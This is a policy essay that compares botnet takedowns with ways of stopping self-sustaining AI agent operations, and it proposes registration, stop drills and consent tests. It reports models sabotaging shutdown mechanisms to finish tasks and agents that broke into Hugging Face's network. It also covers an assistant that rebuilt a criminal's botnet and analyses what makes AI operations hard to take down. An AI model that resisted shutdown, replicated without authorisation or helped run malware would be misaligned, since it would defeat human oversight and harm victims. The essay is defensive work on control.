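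Perez points out that the text any agent's model produces has no effect until a program acts on it, for instance by sending an email or a payment. That program is ordinary software that uses passwords and accounts. If another company controls the account, that company can close it to stop the action, whichever model the agent uses.

### Networks and domain names

Botnet malware depends on orders, so defenders can take over the channel that carries them. A copy of an AI agent with its own model and instructions might not need any orders. In that case, sinkholing would not cut it off from anything it needs. Defenders also couldn't send an uninstaller through the command channel, which is how police removed Emotet and the FBI removed Qakbot.

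An AI operation might still depend on outside connections. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board, and any agent that rents servers, uses a company's model or sells something needs a network connection. Network operators can block machines that defenders have identified, and seizing domains would still help against an operation with a website or a shared meeting point. These measures would probably slow a scattered operation rather than stop it.

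WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread on its own in 2017, shows that defenders can sometimes stop software that runs without commands from an operator. Marcus Hutchins, who wrote MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, stopped the ransomware by registering a domain name that the program checked before it locked any files. WannaCry reached somewhere between 3 million and 16 million computers but encrypted files on only a couple of hundred thousand. The worm still circulates. Registering the domain worked because every copy checked the same one, and a future operation may have no such shared dependency.

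Police can sometimes remove malicious code without using a command channel. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete backdoors that hackers had left on hundreds of American servers, and it entered each server through the backdoor. For an AI operation, this would work only if the AI's copies left a way in. Otherwise, defenders would have to ask each owner to wipe the machine, which is slow, as the clean-up of Conficker showed.

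Unlike ordinary malware, an AI agent reads messages, so defenders could tell it to stop. Perez cites one agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. But other agents resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues, whom Perez also cites, ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. In a separate test using realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time.

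Sending a stop message may therefore be worth trying, but nobody should rely on it. A system that obeys any stranger's stop command is also easy to sabotage. Perez concludes that stopping an agent requires controls it can't alter or get around, which again means controls on its accounts, connections and power.

### Money

Seizing money from botnet operators hurts them, but the infected machines keep running. An AI operation that rents its hardware depends on money more directly, because the host will cut it off when it can't pay. The agents in the OpenLife experiment, for example, kept running only because the researchers gave them an allowance.

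Rohlf listed legitimate ways for an agent to earn money, including freelance writing, software development and rewards for reporting security flaws. A single large reward might pay for several months of computing. In 2024 he still considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. Models have since copied themselves in laboratory tests, but the OpenLife agents' tiny earnings suggest that his doubts about income have held up better than his doubts about replication.

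Stablecoin issuers could freeze an agent's tokens, as they apparently did in the Qakbot case, and exchanges can refuse to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary currency. Lawmakers could bar payment companies from opening accounts for unregistered agents, or require them to check large transfers by agents. Big exchanges would probably comply, but decentralised services would be harder to regulate.

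American prosecutors can sue property itself, as they did with the money from Qakbot, so they might not need to show that an AI system legally owns anything. They would still have to connect the money to a crime, which could be difficult if the system had earned it honestly. No court appears to have considered such a case.

Freezing an AI operation's money does much less against copies of the AI running on hijacked machines, because the machines' owners pay for the electricity. Those copies could still need money for other purposes, but freezing their wallet would not shut them down.

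### People

Arrest has no equivalent for a software agent. Rohlf expected the threat of arrest to deter AI agents less than it deters people, writing that "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." He took this as a reason not to rely on deterrence against cybercrime in general. The botnet cases support his view even for human criminals, since the alleged leaders of Qakbot and Gameover Zeus stayed in Russia, out of reach of arrest.

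If an AI operation has a human sponsor, police can arrest that person. They can also pursue people who knowingly rent it servers or open accounts for it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems, which might reach people who are helping one without realising it.

The lack of a sponsor could also help defenders. If they removed every copy of an operation that had no human behind it, nobody would be left to rebuild it as Emotet's operators rebuilt theirs. But one missed copy might start spreading again, and with an open-weight model, an unrelated person could start a similar operation from scratch.

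### Acting before an operation spreads

Some researchers have studied the prospect of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that could run hacking campaigns for weeks without supervision. They think defenders are more likely to eliminate such an operation before it spreads across several countries, cloud providers and hijacked systems. After that, they expect defenders mostly to raise its costs and slow it down. They describe their proposed countermeasures as unvalidated starting points.

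The botnet record partly supports this view, although wide distribution alone did not protect Emotet, because it still depended on a small central tier. The copies in a young AI operation would probably share several dependencies, such as one cloud account, one wallet and one model provider. They might stop sharing these as the operation spread, leaving defenders fewer places where a single action would stop most copies.

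Acting early requires detecting the operation early, and the evidence may be split between companies. A host might see an unusual customer, a payment company an unusual wallet, and a victim an unexplained intrusion. Each sign could look harmless alone, so the companies would need a routine way to compare them. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified their shared problem in July only after comparing stolen credentials.

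Decoys could also help. In one experiment, AI attackers directed about 90% of their commands at fake resources that defenders had planted. More capable agents may be harder to fool, but a decoy also alerts its owner to an intruder.

### Rebuilding with an AI assistant

AI is already helping people run botnets. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, had more than 200 logs of his sessions with Google's Gemini in March and April 2026.

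Security software had begun blocking the connections he used, so on 23 March he told the assistant to move the botnet to a new command server. The assistant set up the new server in six minutes. The infected computers did not reconnect at first, and the assistant worked out why after he returned from a break. All eight were reconnected 2 hours and 40 minutes after he started. Over the month, he wrote only 11% of the text in the sessions, and the assistant did all the programming.

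TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but have less impact if attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond. It advises defenders to combine server removals with network blocking and to watch for infected machines trying to reconnect. This advice is sensible and resembles what police did in the Emotet and Qakbot operations.

The case is weaker evidence about takedowns than the six minutes suggest, because the criminal still controlled his old server and all eight machines and could direct them to the new one. If police had sinkholed the botnet, he would have lost control of the machines, and an assistant could not have recovered them just by setting up another server. He might have had to infect the clinic again.

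Emotet's return was delayed because its operators had to find infected machines again, not because they had to set up servers. Many of the booters that police seized in December 2022 were back within a day. ChatGPT had been out for only two weeks, so AI probably had little to do with their quick return. An assistant like the one in this case mostly speeds up server setup, which experienced criminals could already do quickly. It makes more difference to people who lacked the skill, and there may be many of them.

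The criminal had also added a shared dependency by relying on a model that Google runs. The assistant refused his request for a self-spreading program, and he gave up on such requests when he couldn't get around a refusal. Google could also have closed his account if it had noticed him. An open-weight model would have removed both obstacles, but he would have needed suitable hardware or a host willing to rent it to him.

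### Hutchins's case for ordinary defences

Hutchins, who has helped with several botnet takedowns, thinks that security companies exaggerate the threat from AI. He argues that self-spreading malware is decades old and that most criminals would rather buy a ready-made service than build something with AI. If he is right, the dental-clinic botnet is an oddity. He calls AI-automated attacks extremely rare and recommends older measures, such as limiting which machines can connect to one another, giving accounts only the access they need, and automatically isolating a computer that shows clear signs of an intrusion.

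One of his arguments is about speed. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to another, or to gain higher access. That time was already falling before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain the whole trend. Many organisations take longer than 29 minutes to approve a response, and replacing their analysts with AI would not fix that delay.

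Hutchins also cites the AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending it. He estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. However, the success rate was still rising with the amount of computing allowed, so three in ten is not an upper limit. Also, the agents that attacked Hugging Face got into a defended network.

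His advice is about keeping intruders out and doesn't cover what police should do about copies already running elsewhere. It still applies to takedowns, because an operation that runs on hijacked hardware needs a supply of poorly secured machines, as Emotet did. Fewer people own powerful graphics processors than Windows computers, so it may be easier to persuade the graphics processor owners to secure their machines.

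### Who may order a stop

Police needed legal powers for every botnet takedown, and those powers came from the crimes involved. An AI operation that broke into computers would give them the same grounds. American police could use the seizure warrants and remote-search rule they used against Qakbot, and police elsewhere could use their own countries' laws. If an operation rents its servers, pays its bills and breaks no identifiable law, a host could still end the contract under its terms of service, but it is unclear who could order the host to do so.

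Perez, a law professor, finds that no AI-specific law or order in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Congress has passed no such law, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026. An executive order signed a week before the June directive recognises the risk from agents but does not specify who may stop one. State laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose.

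Officials therefore had to improvise in June. They used export controls without publishing the directive or stating its legal basis, and pointed to a method of getting around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that no harm had been shown. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The episode supports both sides of the argument about emergency powers, because the government could act within days, but millions of people lost a service on evidence that outsiders could not examine.

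Other countries have gone a little further. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and companies that use such systems must suspend them in some circumstances. According to Perez, the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. South Korea's law provides for an emergency shutdown, but only at an agency's request. Perez compared 40 laws, policies and company frameworks and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping AI systems.

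He also studied about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI, using two language models from different companies to classify them independently. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, the system was not stopped. In cases such as fraud and deepfakes, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority. In cases involving physical harm or agents, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system. The incidents come from a public database, so they include only what people reported, and few if any resemble a self-sustaining operation. But they suggest that a new legal power would achieve little by itself if the operator had never kept a working way to halt its agents.

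Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to halt an agent at each point where someone could do so, and an emergency public power over infrastructure. He also wants supervisors and independent evaluators to have access to the evidence for a stop, and backup arrangements in case the stop fails. The power over infrastructure fits the botnet comparison well because defenders have the most control at hosts and model providers. Lawmakers would need to limit this power, for example with quick court review and published conditions for restarting. Police would still need foreign partners to reach companies abroad, as they did with botnets.

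### If copies have spread worldwide

Some proposals go far beyond anything police have done to a botnet. Vermeer (2025) examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He assumed that a rogue AI was, or soon would be, running worldwide and threatening human well-being and the survival of the US government. He chose measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

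One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the continental United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would protect many of the computers inside, but the pulse could badly damage power grids. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

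Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might have some influence over the domain name system, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based there. But other computers keep copies of the same records, and software can connect without domain names. Disconnecting the physical links would involve more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet, while hospitals, banks and emergency services struggled to function.

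The last option is to release other AI tools, either to use up the computing power the rogue system needs or to hunt it down. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising but highly speculative. Defenders could give their tools whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to scavenge for hardware. But a tool independent enough to win might itself be hard to control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. His conclusions do not cover local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he deliberately left out. He notes that these would probably be the better choice whenever defenders know where the AI is running.

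*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An exercise that also included cloud companies, model providers, stablecoin issuers and foreign police would be more like a real botnet takedown. It could test how long each takes to act on the same request, and which would refuse without a court order.

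## Takedown resilience or copy count as the mark of danger

Hosting companies, model providers and police can't treat every large group of AI agents as an emergency, so lawmakers need a way to pick out the dangerous ones. Lawmakers could judge danger by the number of copies or by how well a group survives takedowns. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 preprint from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, describes in unusual detail what would make an AI operation hard to stop, and the number of copies plays almost no part in its account.

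### Four levels of independence

The preprint defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends its own resources and needs no ongoing human participation, which is essentially a self-sustaining AI operation. It describes four levels on the way there:

1. At Level 1, an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money. The sponsor can stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials.
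2. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds and earns at least what it costs to run. It still depends on a particular host, which can stop it however much money it has.
3. At Level 3, the agent can start new instances elsewhere that carry on its work. The researchers call this family of copies a lineage. Stopping one copy no longer stops the lineage.
4. At Level 4, the agent can also change its own methods when platforms or markets change.

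An agent reaches the second level when it breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C_op

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week, and C_op is everything it spends on running over the same period, including on failed attempts.

The researchers call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but their evidence on income is thin. They cite a builder's report that an agent earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model developer's report that its model costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. On those figures an agent might just break even, but the figures cover two different systems, and each comes from people describing their own product. On a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Newer models have probably improved on that, though the OpenLife agents were still far from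 covering their costs in 2026.

An agent that hijacks computers could skip the second level, so the levels are a better description of operations that rent their hardware than of those that steal it.

A company could run a million copies of an agent at Level 1, while a lineage at Level 3 might have only a few dozen.

### When new copies outpace removals

At the third level, *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives a condition for a lineage to persist:

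λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders remove them.

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an agent under one cloud account. If the cloud provider closes the account, all million stop, and the company can't start any more there.

Suppose another operation has 200 copies that share nothing, so defenders have to find and remove each one separately. If the operation adds 8% a day and defenders remove 5%, it grows by 3% a day and doubles in about 23 days. After about nine and a half months it would also have a million copies. If defenders remove 12% a day instead, the operation shrinks by 4% a day, halves in about 17 days and is down to its last copy after about 130 days.

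The starting number of copies has little effect on how long a takedown lasts. If the second operation had begun with 20,000 copies, a hundred times as many, defenders removing 12% a day would need about 243 days to get down to the last one, which is less than twice as long.

### Removals that come all at once

The condition compares two average rates, but most botnet takedowns were decided by losses that came all at once, which an average does not show. Suppose the 200 copies all run at one hosting company, and each day there is a 5% chance that the company closes the account. The operation still loses an average of 5% of its copies a day, but all the losses come on a single day. Its chance of lasting 23 days is about 31%, and of lasting 90 days about 1%. An operation with 200 independent copies and the same average loss would very probably have doubled by day 23.

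Copies that share a dependency can all stop at once, so a defender judging how well an operation would survive a takedown should ask what share of its copies would stop if it lost any one thing. Losing the account would stop all of the million copies that run under it, while no single loss would stop more than one of the 200 copies that share nothing, or 0.5%.

A takedown can also reduce the rate of new infections. Emotet's operators lost the means to infect new machines as well as the machines they already controlled.

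The researchers do recognise shared dependencies elsewhere in the preprint. They compare copies that each hold their own money with copies that share a single wallet, and note that a developer could restrain the copies sharing a wallet by withdrawing the funds. They expect shared wallets to appear first, because developers will want a share of the profits. If they are right, early operations should be easier to stop than the inequality implies.

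### Eight operations compared

The table lists the main cases roughly by size, from largest to smallest. Defenders counted in different ways, so the sizes are only approximate.

| Operation | Copies | Shared dependency | Loss at takedown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisuru and three related botnets, 2026 | More than 3 million devices | Command servers and domains | Not published | Unclear; very large attacks increased in the next quarter, partly from other botnets |
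| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million over nine months, perhaps far fewer at once | Three primary servers | Essentially all machines | Returned in under ten months, much smaller |
| Conficker | Millions at first, nearly 1 million in 2015 | Domain names the malware generated | Operator lost control of the whole botnet | None; operator abandoned it |
| Qakbot, 2023 | About 700,000 over nine months | One top server and the operators' encryption keys | Probably all machines | Small campaign within four months, no comparable botnet since |
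| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | About 200,000 | The way machines found one another | All or nearly all active machines | New malware from the same gang within two months |
| StealC, June 2026 | More than 140,000 computers in two weeks of May, including Amadey's | Control panel supplied to every customer | More than 200 servers and access to 18,000 computers, including Amadey's | Within five months, perhaps with 90% of its earlier servers |
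| Sality, 2026 | More than 15,000 | The way machines found one another | All machines | None reported by mid-November 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | About 700 attackers among tens of thousands of agents | One company's machines and models | All agents, once OpenAI acted | None; after an earlier shutdown on 4 July, about three days |

Size doesn't explain the last two columns. Emotet and Qakbot each lost nearly everything in one action, and Emotet, the larger of the two, came back. Sality had perhaps a hundredth as many machines as Emotet, yet its operator lost contact with every machine he still controlled, according to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet's 23-year run* (2026).

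The operators who recovered had usually kept something they could rebuild from. StealC's operators still had their software and paying customers. They may well rebuild again, since Europol reported no arrests in November, according to Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026).

The fourth column probably makes botnets look more fragile than they are. Police tend to act once they have found a dependency they can cut, so a botnet whose weak point nobody has found wouldn't appear in the table. Eight cases are also too few to rule out a modest effect of botnet size.

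### The case for resilience

The main argument for takedown resilience is that copy count is a poor guide to whether an operation will survive, and the table supports it. A rule against large numbers of copies would also apply to ordinary AI services, which start and stop thousands of instances a day.

Resilience is also closer than copy count to what people usually fear. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish two meanings of autonomy. A system has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning, and execution autonomy if it can resist tampering, censorship and shutdown. Current agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, because an administrator can shut down the servers they run on. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay for things without a person approving each payment, but it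 doesn't prevent that shutdown.

The distinction is useful to a regulator because it separates a capable agent from an unstoppable one. Copy count measures neither kind of autonomy.

Operators can also choose how easy their systems are to stop. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by whether one organisation can reach every agent, and conclude that a deployment's category depends on how a company deploys its agents rather than on how capable they are. Lawmakers can reasonably require a company to keep its agents within reach, but a limit on how many customers it may serve at once would be harder to justify.

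A small operation can matter if nobody can stop it, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues, citing early malware, botnets and blockchains as systems that began on the fringe. Botnets are an awkward example, since most did their worst damage after they had grown large. But defenders who can't stop a small operation may have to deal with a large one later.

### What resilience gets wrong

A resilient operation can be almost harmless. TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* quotes CrowdStrike calling Sality one of the internet's most persistent threats "not because of its payloads but because of the robustness of its architecture". CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's best-documented scheme earned at least $150,000 over about eight years. A regulator who ranked botnets by resilience alone might have put Sality above Qakbot, which helped ransomware groups collect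 millions. Resilience indicates how long a danger could last, so a regulator needs a separate estimate of how much harm the operation could do.

Researchers can assess some of an operation's resilience before anyone tries to stop it, though critics of the marker are partly right that resilience is visible only after such an attempt. Nadji and colleagues showed that researchers can test in a laboratory what malware does when its servers disappear. Before the June action against StealC and Amadey, investigators used AI to find that the two relied on the same infrastructure, according to Help Net Security.

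Such estimates can still be badly wrong. LeMagIT's *Opération Endgame* took the 73 groups of StealC servers as a sign of how hard it was to target a single point of failure, although they all used the control panel that police exploited. An analyst who looked only at the servers in May would have rated StealC as very resilient and would not have expected the June takedown to work. Knowing about the panel might have led the analyst to expect StealC to stay down, but it was active again in November.

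The rating also depends on who is attempting the takedown. Sality kept running for years while police removed parts of it, until one coordinated takedown isolated all of it. The way its machines found one another hadn't become weaker in the meantime. Likewise, an operation at a bulletproof host is more resilient than the same operation at a reputable company that answers police requests.

Defenders could deal with this by rating how well an operation would withstand a specified opponent, as fire doors are rated for 30 or 60 minutes in a standard test. The opponent might be one national police force with domestic court orders, the cooperation of the large cloud companies, and 30 days to act. People could then compare operations fairly, although the rating would be less informative about how they would withstand a determined international effort.

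#### Lawful systems that are hard to stop

Many lawful systems are designed to be resilient. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. Developers of such networks want them to stay available even when some participants are hostile. Cloud companies spread services over several data centres so that a fire in one doesn't interrupt them. Developers of AI agents may have similar reasons to make them resilient, since an agent that relies on one platform can lose its business when the platform suspends its account.

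The cloud service is easy to distinguish from a dangerous operation because its owner can switch it off, even though it can survive a fire. A rule should therefore be based on resilience to a deliberate stop by the person responsible, not resilience to accidents.

Bitcoin is harder to distinguish, because nobody can switch it off. But it follows fixed rules and runs on computers whose owners chose to install it. It doesn't look for new machines or decide on a new way of earning money. An AI agent running on a similar network would be a more difficult case, and Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with such networks. They also warn that many projects in this field are decentralised in name only, so a regulator should check any developer's claim that nobody can stop an agent.

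#### Harm that is over before anyone can respond

Resilience is least useful for judging harm that happens quickly. WannaCry had very low resilience, since anyone could have stopped its encryption by registering one domain name, but it still locked files on about 200,000 computers. One of Aisuru's record attacks lasted 35 seconds. A takedown also cannot make stolen passwords secret again. In November 2026 investigators recovered about 6.4 million stolen credentials belonging to more than 40,000 victims, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026).

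This objection is correct, and supporters of resilience should accept it. A resilience test covers only harm that continues because nobody can end it. Copy count wouldn't have helped much either, since a count in the Medicare case would have found only one agent. Fast harm needs other rules, such as existing laws against hacking and requirements to fix known security flaws.

### What a count is good for

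Copies are easy to count, and a regulator can ask for a count early, without anyone having to attack the operation or wait for it to do damage. A cloud company already knows how many machines each customer rents, because it charges for them. Reid and colleagues recommend limits on the number of agents and on their total spending to contain rogue replication. An unexpected breach of such a limit is a clear sign that something has gone wrong, and software can check for one every minute.

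A large number of copies can also overwhelm defenders. The earlier example assumed that defenders remove a fixed percentage of copies each day, but on hijacked machines they may have to contact each owner, which limits how many they can remove. Suppose they can remove 20 copies a day and the operation grows by 8% a day. The operation shrinks if it has fewer than 250 copies, because it then adds fewer than 20 a day. With 300 copies, it adds 24 a day and keeps growing despite the removals.

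Crawley and Tanaka derive a critical size for cooperating agents, which is another reason to count copies. However, regulators would need to know the loss rate to calculate that size.

Counting becomes less reliable when the operator has a reason to mislead, or when people count different things:

- On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, as Reid and colleagues report. That is an average of 88 agents per person. One agent may also register under many names, so the number of accounts may be far from the number of running agents.
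- In November 2026 police and their partners took 120 servers from CastleRAT and only 14 from Gootloader, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). But Gootloader had infected millions of computers since 2020, according to Presse Augsburg.

A count is therefore easy to get mainly when an honest company counts its own agents. Regulators can use it as a filter to decide where to look, but it is a poor basis for a prohibition, because the operations that most need prohibiting are also the most likely to hide their numbers.

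### Tests that don't need a takedown

Regulators could instead check three things that are easier to observe than resilience and closer to the danger than a count.

#### Whether one identified party can stop every copy

A regulator could ask an operator to name the person or company able to stop every copy, and to keep a current list of where the copies run. A large commercial service should pass this test easily. A worm would fail, and so would StealC, whose developers sold software that customers ran on their own servers. The test should apply to whoever runs the copies, because the developer of an open-weight model can't stop other people's copies, but a hospital that runs the model can stop its own.

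Some lawful systems would struggle with this test. Reid and colleagues find that when agents from several companies share a marketplace or a tool registry, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through it. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted the other companies' business. For these systems, a law could accept a small group of named companies with an agreed procedure, and protect them from liability when they follow it in good faith.

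A central stop control is also a target, because a criminal who steals the right credentials could shut down a hospital's agents, or threaten to. Requiring two people to approve a stop would reduce that risk but slow emergency stops.

#### How long a drill takes

OpenAI would have passed the first test in July 2026, since it controlled every machine its agents ran on. It still took ten days after the final alert to find and shut down the last version of the research model. Regulators should therefore ask for a drill that measures how long an operator takes to stop every copy in a group of agents after being ordered to. The operator can use a stand-in group doing harmless work, so customers keep their service.

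The time limit should depend on how quickly the agents could spread. Palisade's lowest success rate implies growth of 6% an hour. At that rate, the number of copies would double every 12 hours, and a single copy could in theory become more than a million in ten days. The real number would be far lower, because suitable machines would run out. But the calculation suggests a limit of hours for agents that can copy themselves, though it could be longer for those that can't.

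A company that knows when a drill will happen can have its best engineers waiting, so an outside examiner should choose the time. Some drills should preferably fall on weekends, since the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The examiner should also check a week later that nothing has restarted. OpenAI's agents were back within three days of the 4 July shutdown because the company had resumed its tests without finding out what had gone wrong.

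A drill shows how fast a cooperative operator can stop cooperative agents. Containment testing, which Reid and colleagues describe, would be a useful addition. Testers play the part of the agent's model and try to get past the limits placed on it. This would show whether the agents could get beyond the operator's reach before the stop order arrived.

#### Whether copies start without authorisation

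This test checks for copies that nobody approved. Liu and colleagues define self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines "without human supervision". The definition excludes copies made by ordinary scaling software, because the agent doesn't make them.

Air and colleagues distinguish people who deliberately release self-replicating agents from agents that begin to replicate on their own initiative. A law that covered only copying no human had authorised would miss the deliberate releases. A law based on whether the machine's owner had agreed to run the copy would cover both threats. It would apply to botnets, which run on infected computers without the owners' consent, but not to commercial AI services, which run on servers whose owners have agreed to host them.

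The owner's consent is less informative for rented machines, because a hosting company agrees to run whatever its customer installs. There, the operator has to compare the list of approved copies with the copies actually running. Reid and colleagues warn of shadow populations, agents that keep working after an organisation believes it has shut them down. A single stray copy may be an honest mistake, like the saved model version OpenAI found on 29 July. A law could require companies to report strays promptly and reserve penalties for those that ignore or conceal them.

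### Combining the tests in a law

These tests differ in cost, so a law could apply the cheap ones widely and the expensive ones narrowly:

1. An operator whose agents can start other agents or rent computing power would register once it passes a set number of copies or a set level of spending. It would name a responsible party and keep a list of its copies. Nothing is prohibited at this stage, and the number serves only to spare small users the paperwork.
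2. Registered operators would have to pass a drill every year, within a time limit that depends on what their agents can do. An operator that fails would have to reduce the number of agents until it passes.
3. The law would prohibit anyone from deliberately running copies on machines without the owners' consent, or launching agents that no identified party can stop. This would apply to 20 copies as much as to 20 million.

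The first rule would have required OpenAI to register for its July test, because it ran tens of thousands of agents. A drill might have shown that its staff were unsure when to stop a test. The third rule would not have applied, because the agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines, which ordinary hacking law covers, but didn't install copies of themselves there.

The operation with 200 independent copies would fall below most registration thresholds, but the third rule would still apply to it, whether it used hijacked machines or paid for its hardware.

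Criminals won't register or take part in drills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues more generally that regulation may reduce the number of law-abiding deployments but can't rule out anonymous ones, and that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is probably true, but prevalence matters a lot to defenders who can handle only a few operations at a time. A registration rule would also give a hosting company a simple reason to question an unregistered customer whose agents are starting copies.

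The people who launch an agent should stay responsible for it. The researchers consider giving such agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine the agents or require them to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full legal personhood could shield whoever built the agent from liability. They would hold liable those who enable or profit from the agent, especially where required safeguards are missing. A bond seems the most practical option for larger operators, because it could pay for the clean-up if attempts to stop the agent fail.

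### Who would run the tests

Operators would have to run the drills themselves, because only they have access to their systems, but someone else should assess the results. METR's investigation at OpenAI is a useful precedent, but it depended on the company's permission. A law could guarantee examiners access to logs and let them report to the regulator without the company's approval.

Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are better placed to test whether an agent can copy itself, because they already run these experiments in sealed environments. Their results could set the time limit for the drill. Hosting companies and the owners of hijacked machines would usually be the first to see unauthorised copies, and the national response teams that already handle botnet infections could collect their reports.

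Drills involving several companies would need an organiser. Reid and colleagues point to the circuit breakers that halt trading in financial markets, and to how response teams already coordinate on ordinary security incidents. They find that no standards body has yet brought the operators together. A regulator could run a drill by choosing a fictitious operation and asking a cloud company, a model provider and a payment company to cut it off on the same afternoon.

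For criminal operations, police and security companies would have to estimate resilience from outside. They have the most experience, but a security company has an interest in describing its next target as formidable. An inexpensive safeguard would be to record, before each takedown, a forecast of how much capacity the operation will lose and how soon it will recover, and to publish it with the result a year later. The technical reasons for an operation's survival could stay confidential. After twenty or thirty takedowns, lawmakers would know whether anyone can judge resilience in advance, and whether the forecasts did better than a simple ranking by size.
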